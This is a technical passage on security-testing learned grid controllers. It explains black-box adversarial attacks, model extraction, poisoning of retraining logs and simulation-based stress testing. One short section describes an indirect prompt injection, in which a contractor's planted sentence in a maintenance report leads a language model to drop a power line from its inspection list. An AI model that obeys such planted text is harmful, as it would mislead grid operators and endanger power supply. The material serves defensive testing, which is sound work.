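Two similar inputs can correctly lead to different decisions, since every controller has to switch its decision somewhere. For example, if the grid's rules require load shedding at 49.0 hertz or lower and forbid it above that, a controller should shed load at 49.0 hertz but not at 49.01.

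| Frequencies in the pair | Decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 49.00 and 49.01 | Disconnect, do nothing | Legitimate threshold |
| 48.70 and 48.71 | Disconnect, do nothing | Fault: both cases require disconnection |
| 49.60 and 49.61 | Disconnect, do nothing | Fault: neither case allows disconnection |
| 12.00 and 12.01 | Disconnect, do nothing | No working grid runs at this frequency, so the pair matters only if a faulty meter or an intruder can send such readings |

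A pair of nearby inputs that receive different decisions shows a functional fault if both inputs are realistic and at least one decision is wrong. If no rule sets the threshold between the decisions, the tester can simulate both decisions for each input. If the grid stays stable and few customers lose power in every simulation, the threshold's exact position hardly matters. If one of the decisions leads to a blackout for both inputs, the controller made a mistake on the input for which it chose that decision. The same criteria apply to adversarial examples.

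Riccio and Tonella made a similar judgement for two systems that steer a simulated car. They counted a road as realistic if its tightest bend met American design guidelines, which require a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles an hour. The developers had trained one system on varied roads and the other on a single winding road.

| Lane-keeping system | Roads that caused failures at the frontier | Realistic roads among them |
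|---|---|---|
| Trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Trained on one road | 229 | 56 |

Nearly all the roads where the better system began to fail were ones engineers would not build. Its one realistic failure occurred on a road that met the guideline by only 11 centimetres. The other system failed on many ordinary roads.

Images are harder to judge because no guideline defines a recognisable digit. In the same study, people recognised the original digit in 82 of 90 images misclassified by a classifier with 84 per cent accuracy, and in 69 of 90 misclassified by one with 99 per cent accuracy. They were much less sure of their answers for the more accurate classifier, which suggests that many of its failures were borderline cases.

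Weißl and colleagues asked people to label Mimicry's images too. For handwritten digits, 46 per cent of the answers named the original digit and 42 per cent the digit that Mimicry had blended in. People were about as divided as the network, so most of these images probably mark a legitimate boundary. For photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, 47 per cent named the original class and only 9 per cent the one blended in. The network was split on many images that people still clearly leaned towards giving the original label, which suggests that the boundary is misplaced. The evidence is thin, since people saw only ten of Mimicry's images from each dataset.

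## How does an attacker search using only queries?

An attacker needs only one set of false readings that works and can use each response to choose the next query, whereas a fuzzer tries to cover a wide range of inputs. A penetration tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve has to search the way an attacker would.

The attacker is looking for an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model err. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an image network that recognises a tiger cat but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) traces the idea to work on spam filters from 2004. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, when researchers found adversarial examples for deep networks.

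Formally, the attacker starts with an input **x** whose correct output is *y* and looks for a change **δ** such that

*f*(**x** + **δ**) ≠ *y* and |*δᵢ*| ≤ ε for every input *i*

The limit ε should be small enough that *y* remains the correct answer. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For a controller that can only disconnect or do nothing, the two attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

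### Why random changes miss the worst case

Suppose the grid network's score were a simple weighted sum of its readings, *S*(**x**) = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, with each reading scaled from 0 to 1. If an intruder changes the readings by **δ**, the score changes by Σ *wᵢδᵢ*. No term in this sum can be larger than ε|*wᵢ*|, so the largest possible shift is

ε Σ |*wᵢ*| = ε‖**w**‖₁

To lower the score by this amount, the intruder subtracts ε from every reading with a positive weight and adds ε to every reading with a negative weight.

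A fuzzer might instead raise or lower each reading by ε at random. The average shift is then zero. Each term has a variance of ε²*wᵢ*², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the shift is

ε √(Σ *wᵢ*²) = ε‖**w**‖₂

With 400 equal weights *w*, the largest shift is 400ε*w* and the standard deviation is 20ε*w*. The largest shift is therefore 20 standard deviations from the average.

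Suppose every weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.05. The controller disconnects customers if the score exceeds 0.7, and the score is currently 0.8. An intruder who lowers every reading by 0.025 reduces the score by 0.1 and prevents the disconnection. The fuzzer's shifts have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same reduction would be 10 standard deviations below the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent random terms, shows that the probability of this is below *e*⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in 10²¹. At ten queries a second, the fuzzer would need more than three trillion years on average.

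The gap depends on how many inputs the attacker controls. For a colour image with three million numbers and equal weights, the worst case is about 1,700 standard deviations from the mean. For six readings it is only 2.4, and a fuzzer that picks the signs at random hits the worst combination once in 64 attempts. Random testing can therefore be adequate for an intruder who controls a few meters, but the tester learns almost nothing from it about one who controls hundreds.

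A ReLU network applies a single linear formula within each region of its input space, so the calculation holds exactly for changes that stay within one region. For larger changes, the attacker takes small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

To find the worst direction, the attacker needs the signs of the slopes. Changing one reading at a time reveals them, but takes millions of queries for an image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the number by changing all the inputs at once in random directions **u**₁ to **u***ₙ*. They sent two queries for each direction, one on either side of **x**, and estimated the gradient as

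**g** = (1/2*n*σ) · Σ [*S*(**x** + σ**u***ᵢ*) − *S*(**x** − σ**u***ᵢ*)] **u***ᵢ*

where σ sets the size of the change. A direction that raises the score a lot contributes strongly to the estimate, and one that makes no difference contributes nothing. An attacker who wants to lower the score then moves every input by a small step η against the sign of its estimated slope:

**x** ← Π(**x** − η · sign(**g**))

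Here Π returns any input that has moved by more than ε to the limit. The attacker repeats both steps until the output changes.

The estimate can be rough. In the example with 400 equal weights, an intruder who gets three quarters of the signs right achieves half of the worst-case shift, which is enough to prevent the disconnection.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with ε set to 0.05. Each attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class. They tested 1,000 images, or 100 when the network returned only a label. The last column of the table shows how long the median attack would take at the grid network's rate of ten outputs a second.

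| What the network returns | Success rate | Median number of queries | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | 19 minutes |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 83 minutes |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | 3 days |

An attacker who can't see the model's scores has to make a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues sent many slightly altered copies of an image and used how often the model returned the desired class as a score. If 43 of 50 copies get that class, the image lies further inside the desired region than if 26 do. Each estimate takes many queries, which explains the last row.

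Hiding the score means the attacker needs more than 200 times as many queries, but it doesn't prevent the attack. Three days of queries would be easy to notice on a live controller, but an attacker with a stolen copy could easily run them there.

### Walking along the decision boundary

Brendel and colleagues developed a different method for attackers who see only the decision. Their Boundary Attack starts with an input that already produces the wrong output, however different it is from the original, and brings it closer step by step:

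1. Move sideways in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the output is still wrong, take a small step towards the original. If it is not, go back and try another direction.
3. Adjust the size of the steps so that about half of the sideways moves succeed.
4. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The miniature controller from earlier can illustrate what the sideways moves achieve. It disconnects customers if 0.8*v* + 0.6*f* exceeds 0.7, where *v* is the voltage drop and *f* the frequency drop. Suppose both are 0.6, so the score is 0.84. If an intruder hides the frequency drop completely, the score falls to 0.48 and the controller does nothing. By repeatedly halving the gap, as in the search for pairs of similar inputs, the intruder finds that *f* can rise to about 0.37, which is 0.23 from its true value. The intruder then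 moves along the boundary to a voltage drop of 0.49 and a frequency drop of 0.52. This point is only 0.14 from the true readings, and no closer point works.

The walk helps much more when the model has more inputs. In a linear model with 400 inputs, the boundary is typically about 20 times as far away in a random direction as in the best direction.

Brendel and colleagues compared their Boundary Attack with three methods that use the network's gradients. They tested each on five image classifiers and measured the median size of the change needed to alter the label. The Boundary Attack needed the smallest change on one classifier and the second smallest on the other four. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore find changes about as small as those found by an attacker who has the weights.

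*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) notes that random walks of this kind often need many queries. HopSkipJump, a later method, uses the yes-or-no answers near the boundary to estimate a gradient and needs significantly fewer, according to *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (2025).

### Using another model's gradients

An attacker can avoid most or all of the queries by developing the attack on another model. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate network for the same task, calculates adversarial examples from its gradients, and sends them to the real target. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. An intruder who has stolen the grid operator's event logs could prepare the false readings offline and send them once, so a limit on queries would provide no protection.

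An attacker who has no training data can invent inputs, query the target for their labels, and train the surrogate on the results. Papernot and colleagues introduced this variant in 2017. Brendel and colleagues considered it effective for simple data such as handwritten digits but unproven for more complex images.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on image classifiers in 14,950 evaluations. The best combination of two transfer methods changed the target's answer in 78.5 per cent of cases on average. The strongest query attacks also used surrogate models, whether the target returned scores or only labels.

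In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) show how many queries a surrogate can save. They started with the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified. They then added a first step that tries adversarial examples from four surrogates, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which these failed. The table compares both versions with ODS-RGF, a published method that uses surrogate gradients to guide its queries.

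| Attack | Use of surrogates | Success rate | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | To choose directions for queries | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with the added step | To solve the easy cases first | 100% | 117 |

Most such figures come from undefended networks. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct answers for them. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against defended networks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 4/255. The success rate of one of the strongest transfer attacks fell from 87.39 to 2.17 per cent against a defence from 2020.

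Attackers can recover a little of the loss by using a surrogate that has also had adversarial training. This raised the success rate by 6.49 percentage points on average. For an attack that combines surrogates with queries, the success rate against the most robust targets rose from 1.26 to 12.55 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained in the same way. A grid tester should therefore ask how the vendor trained the controller and train the surrogate the same way, since a real attacker might also find out how it was trained.

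### How far to trust a success rate

A tester who finds no adversarial example may have searched badly. Suya and colleagues found several practices in published research that make attacks look weaker or stronger than they are.

Researchers often stop every attack after the same number of steps, typically 10 for untargeted and 40 for targeted attacks. When Suya and colleagues let transfer attacks run for a fixed time instead, one attack's success rate rose from under 20 to nearly 80 per cent. Another attack had looked better than this one at equal numbers of steps, but each of its steps took about twice as long. An attacker has no reason to stop at 40 steps, so Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off and comparing attacks by running time.

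Success on the surrogate is also a poor signal for when to stop refining an attack. In their experiments, attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time after very few steps, but the success rate against the real target kept rising long afterwards.

Easy test conditions hide differences between attacks. Almost every method succeeds against an undefended classifier when the attacker may change the pixels a lot and any wrong answer counts as a success. When Suya and colleagues halved the permitted change to 8/255, some success rates dropped below 60 per cent.

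The feedback available to an attacker matters even more, and researchers have studied some kinds far less than others. In a targeted attack limited to 10,000 queries, the best label-only method succeeded in 20 per cent of cases, compared with nearly 100 per cent for methods given all the scores. The best methods given only the top score mostly did worse than a label-only method, even though they had more information. A low success rate in that setting shows that the methods are immature, so operators have little reason to feel safe because of it.

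All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which Suya and colleagues acknowledge are not a security-critical application. They mention claims that such attacks can be adapted to other targets, such as malware classifiers, but see little evidence that anyone would use extensive tests on images to choose which attack to adapt.

### Codebreaking with known and chosen inputs

Tjoa and colleagues compared an attacker who has training data or a running copy of the system to a codebreaker. In a known-plaintext attack, the codebreaker has some messages and their encrypted versions but did not choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker can have any message encrypted.

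| | Cipher | Grid network |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Key | Weights |
| Known plaintext | Intercepted messages and their encrypted versions | Stolen logs of readings and orders |
| Chosen plaintext | Messages picked by the codebreaker | Readings fed to a copy of the controller |

An attacker who can choose the inputs to a linear model can copy it exactly. With 400 readings, the score *S*(**x**) = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ* has 401 unknowns. The attacker first sets every reading to zero and receives *b*. Setting only the first reading to 1 gives *b* + *w*₁, setting only the second to 1 gives *b* + *w*₂, and so on. The full copy takes 401 queries, or about 40 seconds at the network's pace.

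Stolen logs may reveal less than a running copy of the controller, no matter how many the attacker has. Suppose reading 1 is the power that enters a substation and readings 2 and 3 are the flows that leave it, so that *x*₁ = *x*₂ + *x*₃ in every log entry. Weights of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ then produce the same scores on those entries as *w*₁ + *c*, *w*₂ − *c* and *w*₃ − *c*, for any *c*. An intruder with one falsified meter needs to know how the controller responds when the flows do not balance, and can learn this by querying a running copy but not from the logs.

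If the controller returns only its order, each query yields at most one bit. The attacker can find 400 points on the decision boundary by bisection, using about 20 queries for each point and roughly 8,000 in total, and then calculate the boundary from them. This recovers only the ratios between the weights, because doubling every number in the formula, including the threshold, doesn't change any order, but the ratios are enough to predict the controller's orders.

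A ReLU network takes more work, because its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. But these bends also give the units away. The invented controller from the section on extreme values ordered the disconnection of 0.5 · max(0, *x* − 40) − 0.4 · max(0, *x* − 90) megawatts at a line loading of *x* per cent. An attacker who knows only that it has two such units might send six queries:

| Loadings | Orders in MW | Straight line through them |
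|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 80 | 10 and 20 | 0.5*x* − 20 |
| 100 and 110 | 26 and 27 | 0.1*x* + 16 |

The first two lines meet at 40 and the last two at 90, so the units switch on at these loadings. The slope rises by 0.5 at the first bend and falls by 0.4 at the second. The attacker now has all four numbers in the formula.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended this approach to networks with several layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), and cryptographers have since worked on versions that need only labels. The approach relies on precise measurements, so a controller that rounds its output heavily is harder to copy.

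An attacker seldom needs an exact copy of the target model. According to Suya and colleagues, a surrogate for a transfer attack only has to share the target's weaknesses, which is easier than matching its answer on every input. Even approximate copying can take many queries, though. One method that needs no training data sends at least four million to copy a classifier of small photographs.

Engineers usually want a controller to give similar orders in similar states of the grid. This smoothness lets a network handle new situations, but it also lets an attacker learn from every query. Codebreakers don't have this advantage, because cryptographers design a cipher so that similar messages have completely different encrypted versions, which stops a codebreaker from approaching the key gradually.

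### Poisoning a system that learns from its own log

Unlike the attacks so far, which all leave the network unchanged, poisoning changes what the network learns when the operator retrains it on logged events. The intruder supplies false data before the retraining, and the damage lasts after the intruder has gone.

A one-number model shows how a few false events can have a large effect. Suppose the operator fits the rule *y* = *kx*, where *x* is the drop in frequency in hertz and *y* the number of megawatts to disconnect. The usual method, least squares, sets

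*k* = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* / Σ *xᵢ*²

The log contains 100 genuine events, each with a drop of 0.5 hertz and a correct order of 40 megawatts, so *k* is 80. An intruder adds five false events, each with a drop of 1.5 hertz and an order of zero. The numerator stays at 2,000, but the denominator rises from 25 to 36.25, so *k* falls to about 55. At the next drop of 0.5 hertz, the controller will disconnect less than 28 megawatts instead of 40, a 31 per cent reduction caused by fewer than 5 per cent of the events.

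The extreme values cause most of the harm because the formula squares them. If a check on the log allowed only drops that had occurred before, the intruder could add five events with a drop of 0.5 hertz and an order of zero. *k* would then fall only to about 76, and the controller would still disconnect 38 megawatts. A tester can measure the harm on a copy of the training system by planting false events, retraining, and comparing the controller's orders before and after.

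Learning from past decisions adds a further danger if the log records the network's own orders as correct. An intruder who once tricks the network into doing nothing then also creates an example that trains it to do nothing. The intruder may not need access to the log. Berghoff and colleagues point out that developers often start with data sets and partly trained networks from other suppliers, any of whom could have tampered with them.

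### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can target a component built on a language model without any calculation, by placing instructions in the material it processes. The model receives this material and the operator's instructions as one stream of text, and may follow the attacker's instructions. NIST's taxonomy calls this attack indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a grid operator uses a language model to read maintenance reports and recommend which power lines to take out of service. A contractor who can file reports adds a sentence asking the reader to treat a certain line as already inspected. A person would see that the sentence doesn't prove the line was inspected, but the model might drop the line from its list. The contractor doesn't need access to the model's scores or gradients, and may need only one attempt.

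A tester can check for this with a metamorphic relation. The tester inserts a harmless instruction into each field that an outsider can write to, and compares the recommendations with and without it. They should be identical, since the instruction contains no information about the equipment. A language model can give different answers to the same text, so the tester has to run both versions several times. The number of possible wordings is unlimited, so passing with 100 of them is weak evidence that the system will pass with the next.

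### How physical limits restrict the attacker

In the worst-case calculation, the intruder could change all 400 readings independently, but an actual intruder may reach only six meters. With equal weights of 0.01, six readings can lower the score by at most 0.06 even if each changes across its entire range, which is too little to prevent the disconnection in the example. If those six readings each had a weight of 0.05 instead, the same intruder could lower the score by up to 0.3. The tester should therefore search only among the readings identified as exposed in the risk analysis, and allow larger changes to them.

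Consistency checks restrict the attacker further, but their effect depends on the weights. Suppose a check requires all the changes to add up to zero. If the 400 weights are equal, the score cannot change, because increases in some readings cancel decreases in others. If half the weights are 0.01 and the other half −0.01, the worst-case changes already add up to zero, so the check does not reduce the attacker's effect on the score. A tester cannot tell which case applies without including the check in the search.

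Water plants have similar constraints. If a tank with a base of 100 square metres receives 50 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 20, its water level should rise by 30 centimetres an hour. An intruder who freezes the level reading to hide an overflow also has to falsify a flow reading, or a comparison of the level, inflow and outflow readings will reveal the tampering.

Sánchez Collado, who reviewed 34 published studies of attacks on learned components in power grids, considers false data realistic only if they are physically plausible and obey the communication protocol. He warns against applying results from image benchmarks directly to power grids. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, where the features of a data packet are so correlated and constrained that an attacker cannot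 adjust each one freely, as with pixels. These constraints are good reasons to expect lower success rates than for images, but testers have to measure how much lower on the particular installation.

### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, question whether attackers use such methods outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

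Apruzzese and colleagues then examined an operational detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that fraudsters had used for decades.

In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winning and third-placed teams both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries and were the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences, and only three of them gave a cost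 in money.

Real systems are also harder to query than those in experiments. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block mass querying. The filter does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which message triggered which layer. The load-shedding network would be even harder to query because outsiders normally have no way to send it readings and see its orders.

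*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics staged some of the supposedly real attacks in the literature. These staged attacks show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would want to carry it out.

Apruzzese and colleagues recognise that the evidence has limits. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A database can record an attack only if someone notices it and reports the cause, and a few subtly falsified readings might look like a faulty sensor. Phishing is also a mass business in which cheap tricks are profitable, whereas the patient, state-backed groups that Sánchez Collado expects to attack the energy sector can spend months preparing for one target.

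An intruder would probably choose the easiest route. One who can send commands to the circuit breakers has no need to deceive the neural network. Falsifying the meter readings it receives makes sense only if the meters are easier to reach than the breakers, or if the intruder wants the blackout to look like a mistake by the controller.

A tester should begin with simple attacks, such as freezing a reading, replaying yesterday's data or swapping two sensors, and ask experienced grid engineers what else they would try. A directed search should follow, because it can find dangerous combinations that nobody thought of. The tester can then estimate how many random attempts would be needed to find the same combination. If one in 64 attempts succeeds, an unskilled intruder could find it by luck, and the operator should fix that weakness before others. If the chance is one in 10²¹, only an attacker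 with a copy of the controller or a good surrogate model is likely to find it.

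## How is a whole control system tested in simulation?

Most of the tests described so far check one order against one set of readings. But in service, each order changes the grid and therefore the next readings, so a series of orders can cause harm even if each one looks right.

Suppose a power station fails and leaves a small grid 60 megawatts short. The frequency has fallen to 49.0 hertz, and each megawatt of imbalance changes it by 0.005 hertz per second. The controller checks the frequency ten times a second and orders 10 megawatts of load to be disconnected whenever the frequency is at or below 49.0 hertz and lower than at the previous check. Six orders would restore the balance. But if each order takes effect after 0.3 seconds, the frequency keeps falling long enough for the controller to issue nine. The grid then has 30 megawatts too much power, and unless something else responds,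 the frequency passes 51.5 hertz after about 19 seconds. A tester who examined the nine orders separately would accept them all, because the frequency was low and falling each time.

A controller can often recover from a wrong decision. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) ran a learned driver 1,000 times in CARLA, a driving simulator, and forced it to steer fully left or right at random moments. Each ten-second run contained 100 steering decisions. Forcing one decision never caused a collision, and forcing 50 caused a collision in only 11.5 per cent of runs.

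### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

A simulation of the whole control loop needs a model of the grid and a sequence of disturbances **x**, such as equipment faults and changes in demand. It produces a course of events *f*(**x**) that either meets or violates the requirement ψ. Corso and colleagues define three tasks for such a simulation.

| Task | What the tester looks for | Question about the grid |
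|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any **x** with *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ | Can the frequency leave its limits at all? |
| Most likely failure | The **x** with the largest *p*(**x**) among those with *f*(**x**) ∉ ψ | Which failure should engineers expect first? |
| Failure probability | *P*[*f*(**x**) ∉ ψ], with **x** drawn from *p* | How often will a failure happen? |

As before, *p*(**x**) is the model of how likely each sequence is.

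Estimating a small probability by plain simulation takes many runs. If one event in a million causes a failure, a million runs produce only one failure on average. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous disturbances more often than they occur. It draws each disturbance **x** with probability *q*(**x**) instead of its real probability *p*(**x**), and counts each failure as *p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**) instead of 1. Suppose the 0.3-second delay occurs in one event in 1,000 but the tester uses it in half of all runs. Each failure then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If every run with that delay fails and no other run does, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which equals the true failure probability.

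### Turning a requirement into a number

A search works better if it can tell a narrow escape from a comfortable pass. Suppose the frequency *F* must stay between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. The smallest margin during a run is

ρ = min over *t* of min(*F*(*t*) − 47.5, 51.5 − *F*(*t*))

A positive ρ means the run met the requirement, and a negative ρ measures how far the run fell short. The table gives ρ for 20-second runs of the example with different delays.

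| Delay before an order takes effect | Load disconnected | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 MW | 1.425 Hz |
| 0.1 seconds | 70 MW | 1.395 Hz |
| 0.2 seconds | 80 MW | 0.720 Hz |
| 0.3 seconds | 90 MW | −0.185 Hz |

The margin ρ shrinks with every step, so a search that minimises it moves towards longer delays. A pass/fail oracle would return three passes and then a failure, without indicating which way to search.

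Engineers can write more complicated requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time, and software can then calculate the margin from the formula. For "always", it takes the minimum over time, as above, and for "eventually" it takes the maximum. If the frequency must return to 49.8 hertz within a minute, the margin is the highest value of *F*(*t*) − 49.8 during that minute.

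If the tester also sets a limit for the flow on a power line, the frequency and flow margins need scaling to their permitted ranges. Otherwise a frequency margin of 1.4 hertz will count as smaller than a comfortable flow margin of 50 megawatts, and the search won't prioritize the line until it is almost overloaded.

The number of possible disturbance sequences grows quickly with the length of the run. If each second allows a choice of ten disturbances, a 50-second run has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Corso and colleagues compare several ways of searching them. General-purpose optimisers treat the whole sequence as a single input and require only its final score, so they suit a closed simulator but become difficult to use for long runs. Path-planning methods build the sequence step by step and reuse promising beginnings, but usually require access to the simulator's state. Reinforcement learning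 trains an adversary to choose the next disturbance, which suits long runs but can require many simulations.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. An adversary chooses a disturbance *x* at each step, given the current state *s*, and receives a reward:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every step before the end
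- −*d* if the run ends without a failure, where *d* measures how far it was from one
- a fixed bonus *R* if the run ends in a failure

In the grid example, *d* could be the smallest margin. If *R* is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more likely way to do so. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so three successive swings in demand with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and earn −6.9. A one-in-a-million event followed by two ordinary steps with a probability of 0.9 each earns −14.0. If both sequences cause a blackout, the adversary prefers the swings in demand.

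That preference is wrong for an intruder, who picks whatever works. A security tester could keep the logarithms for weather and demand but drop them for the readings the intruder controls, and limit those readings to what the intruder could send.

Many simulators do not reveal their internal state or let a tester set disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues therefore control only the seed, the number that starts a simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of seed sequences:

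1. **Follow the tree.** At each step, choose the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average reward after that seed, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has visited this point, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. **Add a branch.** From time to time, try a new seed.
3. **Finish the run** with random seeds.
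4. **Update the averages** for every seed on the path.
5. **Repeat**, and keep the run with the highest total reward.

### Near misses with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision avoidance system described earlier. According to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), ACAS X replaces the rules of TCAS with large cost tables calculated by dynamic programming, a method for optimising sequences of decisions. It isn't a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the researchers had to test it from outside.

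Each simulated encounter lasted up to 50 seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model based on US radar data set the starting positions. The simulated pilots obeyed every first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled the manoeuvres that the advisories did not specify.

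The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. These are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to near collisions and the search then steered the pilots towards them. In the remaining encounters, a near collision may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

The individual failures were more useful to the developers than the totals. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots began to respond. An aircraft that had been told to climb was by then below the other, so obeying brought them closer together. With three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate, which they do by exchanging messages in pairs to agree which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting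 messages and were told to follow the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions at all.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. The search found near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X in 10 of 2,700 starting situations, and near collisions that occurred only with TCAS in 22 of another 2,700. ACAS X therefore did better overall but had its own weaknesses. It alerts later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Before an update, an operator could compare the new version of the grid network with the old one in the same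 way.

### Fuzzing a learned policy

Pang and colleagues developed MDPFuzz, a tool that looks for many different failures instead of the most likely one. It tests policies, which are functions that choose an action for each state. It changes only the starting state of a run, because changing a later state could produce an impossible jump, such as a car suddenly appearing in another lane.

Like the fuzzers for single inputs, it keeps promising cases and alters them again. A start is promising if the policy earns less reward than before or passes through an unfamiliar sequence of states. To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates the density of a sequence as

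*p*(*s*₀) · Π [*p*(*sₜ*, *sₜ*₊₁) / *p*(*sₜ*)]

where a low value indicates a new kind of run. The formula needs only the states that a tester can observe, not the activations inside the network.

The table shows each policy's results, averaged over three 12-hour campaigns. ACAS Xu is related to ACAS X, and the tested version replaces its tables with 45 neural networks.

| Policy | Starts tested | Crashes found | Crashes per 1,000 starts |
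|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| Driving, imitation of an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
| ACAS Xu, neural version | 161,543 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |
| Three cooperating agents | 531,200 | 81 | 0.2 |

Pang and colleagues then retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes, using correct actions they had labelled by hand. A new campaign found 29 crashes, down from 139, and performance on 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. Since they used the same fuzzer both times, the result does not show how many crashes a different search would find.

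They also reported that the search for unfamiliar sequences helped to find more crashes. Mazouni, Gotlieb and two co-authors (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found serious errors in the original program. In the task with cooperating agents, for example, it stored each run's final state instead of its starting state, so the fuzzer went on to alter runs that were already over. After they corrected the errors, a simpler fuzzer guided only by reward found more failures in three of the four tasks they repeated.

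They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. Both beat random testing on six. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, and 175 per cent more on ACAS Xu. On most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating familiarity than running tests. Trying 20 other settings gave similar results.

Neither fuzzer beat random testing on the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, even though the failures were clustered, which a good search should have exploited. The policy failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starts, the lowest rate in the study. Controllers for critical systems should fail even less often, so a grid tester should always run random tests alongside a fuzzer to check that the fuzzer is helping.

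### Learned grid controllers and simulated opponents

Most public tests of learned grid controllers come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition that began in 2019. Its controllers relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect at substations or by adjusting generators, without cutting off customers. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists two 2020 competition tracks on robustness and reports its own experiments on the standard test grid, which has 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators.

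To test robustness, researchers add an opponent that disconnects power lines during the simulation. *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment* (2025) limits how many lines its opponent can disconnect in total and per attack, fixes the interval between attacks, and has the opponent target the most heavily loaded lines. With a total of six lines, two per attack and an interval of 100 steps, the opponent can attack three times, and the controller has 100 steps to recover after each attack. A real intruder might attack again immediately, so a tester should vary the interval as well as the lines.

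Results are also hard to compare when studies use different opponents. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the opponents in two of the studies it covers attacked different power lines.

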